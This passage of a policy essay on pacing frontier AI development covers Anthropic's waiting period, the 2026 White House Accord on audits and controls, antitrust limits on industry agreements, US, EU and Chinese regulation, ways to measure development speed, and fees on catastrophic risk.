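### What the companies have done since

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

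Anthropic has also adopted a shorter version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

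Suppose Anthropic needs 60 days to build each new model with help from the last one. It could build about six a year without a wait, five with a 14-day wait, and fewer than three with a 75-day wait. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's price could have many causes, but the rise is a small piece of evidence against the claim that no listed company can afford to slow down.

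OpenAI paused in September in response to an accident, not an agreement about speed, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic's own restraint has not stopped new releases either. It replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 between late October and early December. Google, Meta and xAI have signed the White House Accord but don't appear to have adopted a waiting period like Anthropic's.

That doesn't yet prove that Anthropic's rivals will refuse to slow down. In the pacing outcome of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader slows down first, the follower continues at full speed until it catches up, and then both go slowly. The test will be whether OpenAI or Google slows down after catching up with Anthropic.

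### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg attended the White House meeting, and Greg Brockman represented OpenAI (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

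Gan describes the accord's text. Each company agrees to put in place four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

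The companies also say they are "committed to" meeting regularly to set safety standards, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. The accord has no penalties, does not require companies to publish the audits, and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described the accord as only "morally binding".

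The government presented this as an alternative to regulation. At the signing, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

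In Gan's model, the accord can make AI safer but can't slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as it did before. Suppose the audits led all three developers to raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 to 25 per cent. They would respond by putting the remaining 75 per cent into capability research, up from 50, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. If they kept the safety share at 25 per cent and also followed a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4 per cent.

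The developers in that calculation have nothing left for customers, which no real company would accept. Real developers would probably speed up less than Gan's figures suggest, so the audits might do more good. His main point still holds, because a safety audit doesn't remove the reward for arriving first.

The audits could support an agreement on speed if they showed each company what the others were building. The accord doesn't currently require this, but the SI Force has given developers until the end of December to hire the auditors.

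### Would an agreement be legal?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models would limit what customers can buy, and a court might treat it much like an agreement to limit production. Good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected professional engineers' argument that price competition would endanger public safety. It held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

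In a 1969 precedent involving research, the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back devices that reduce pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. An AI pact would have the opposite purpose, holding back the dangerous product so that safety work could catch up. But an AI company could also use "safety" as an excuse to postpone an expensive improvement.

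The law is more tolerant of technical standards. According to Justice Department guidance cited by Gan, courts weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of condemning them automatically. Common tests for dangerous abilities would fit this approach fairly well, but a limit on development speed would fit badly because the statute behind the guidance generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint venture. Gan notes that even the regular meetings in the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

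Companies don't need an antitrust exemption to slow down individually, as Anthropic has, to jointly ask Congress for a law, or to obey a limit set by Congress or a regulator. They do need one to negotiate the limit themselves or adjust it faster than Congress can.

A suitable antitrust exemption would cover waiting periods, limits on training or research, and the information needed to check them, but not prices, wages or the division of customers. Gan suggests a similar distinction but doesn't claim that such an exemption would be harmless. One model is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. For AI, the exemption should also expire unless renewed, so that a temporary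 safety measure doesn't become a permanent cartel.

### What the law requires now

No American law limits how fast companies can develop AI. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

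The review is voluntary, and three months later the government still hadn't published its framework. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked Trump to release it. If the rules are secret, a company can't know whether the government is reviewing its rivals the same way.

California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is trivial for a company with $50 billion in sales. The White House has proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws, but it was not yet in force in July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

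Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees for frontier AI, but would let federal law override state law on more ordinary questions such as labelling AI content. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. That may improve the chances of a federal safety law, but Trump can still veto one.

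The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for that same company. It can also have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market. This could delay a release in Europe, but the law doesn't limit how fast developers do research, and a developer could keep using a withdrawn model in its own laboratories outside Europe.

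### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't show either government how fast the other is developing AI.

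The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

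None of this limits the speed of AI development, and the two governments can see much less of what happens in each other's laboratories than American companies would if they shared evaluators. Going by Fudenberg and Koh's models, the governments are far from the conditions for a joint slowdown unless both come to see the danger as very high.

Amodei wants talks with China and tighter export controls, for which he supports three bills. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Export controls would protect that advantage during an American slowdown. But they may also make China less willing to accept limits, since it could suspect the United States of trying to make its lead permanent. Parekh reports that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have been on opposite sides of the dispute over China all year, so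 even signatories of the White House Accord disagree about it.

### How could anyone measure the pace?

An agreement to slow down needs a measure that rivals can check and can't easily get around. Regulators have several candidates.

| What the limit would apply to | How inspectors could check it | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | Chip counts and data-centre records | Find better training methods |
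| Scores on tests of ability | Test internal models regularly | Hold back the best model, or avoid training for the tests |
| Share of computing power used for research | Records of what each chip is doing | Describe research as customer service or safety work |
| Time before a new model can help with research | Dates in company records | Call a new model a minor update |

Training compute is becoming a poor guide to capability, though it looks like the easiest quantity to measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Public estimates of the compute used had typically been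 too high.

This is awkward for existing law, because California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. On Kaplan's figures, most of the year's Claude models would fall below that line. The European threshold is ten times lower. An outside estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), is that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a limit on training compute would have to fall sixfold every year to hold capability steady.

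Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on the total computing power a company uses for research, including experiments, might therefore work better than a limit on each training run. A limit on the total would also come close to Gan's common rule. But inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments at night.

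Measuring capability directly makes more sense in principle, since capability creates the danger, but the measurements are too imprecise for a strict limit. METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. If a law limited companies to 1.5 times the old pace, regulators couldn't tell from those estimates whether Anthropic had complied.

A waiting period is cruder but easier to enforce, because inspectors mainly need two dates and a firm definition of a new model. They could use capability tests to decide which models count as new. Evaluators with employee-level access would be well placed to run these tests, since they could see a model before the company decided whether to call it new.

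### Making developers pay for risk

A government could also let companies choose their own speed but make dangerous development more expensive through liability, which makes developers pay for harm after they cause it. Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside regulation, and opposes letting companies escape it by complying with a safety law. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks liability isn't enough on its own. Courts can award damages without predicting a disaster, but after the worst disasters nobody could collect the money.

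Under a fee on risk, a developer would pay in advance for the danger it creates. If a model adds a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the fee would be $1 billion a year. The developer would save money by making the model safer or delaying its release. The government could collect the fee from every company before a disaster bankrupted any of them, and the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

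The risk is hard to estimate. If experts could say only that the chance was between 0.01 and 1 per cent, the right fee could be anything from $100 million to $10 billion. Developers would lobby for the low figure and could move their work to a country that didn't charge a fee.

Gan's thresholds for accepting a month's delay suggest how large a fee would have to be. The threshold was 2.75 per cent for a racing developer that counted the harm its research did to all three companies, and 0.25 per cent under a common rule. A fee would have to make the developer weigh the danger at 11 times the three companies' own losses to have the same effect as the common rule. The public's losses in a catastrophe could easily be ten times the companies', so a fee that covered everyone's losses, including the companies', might be high enough.
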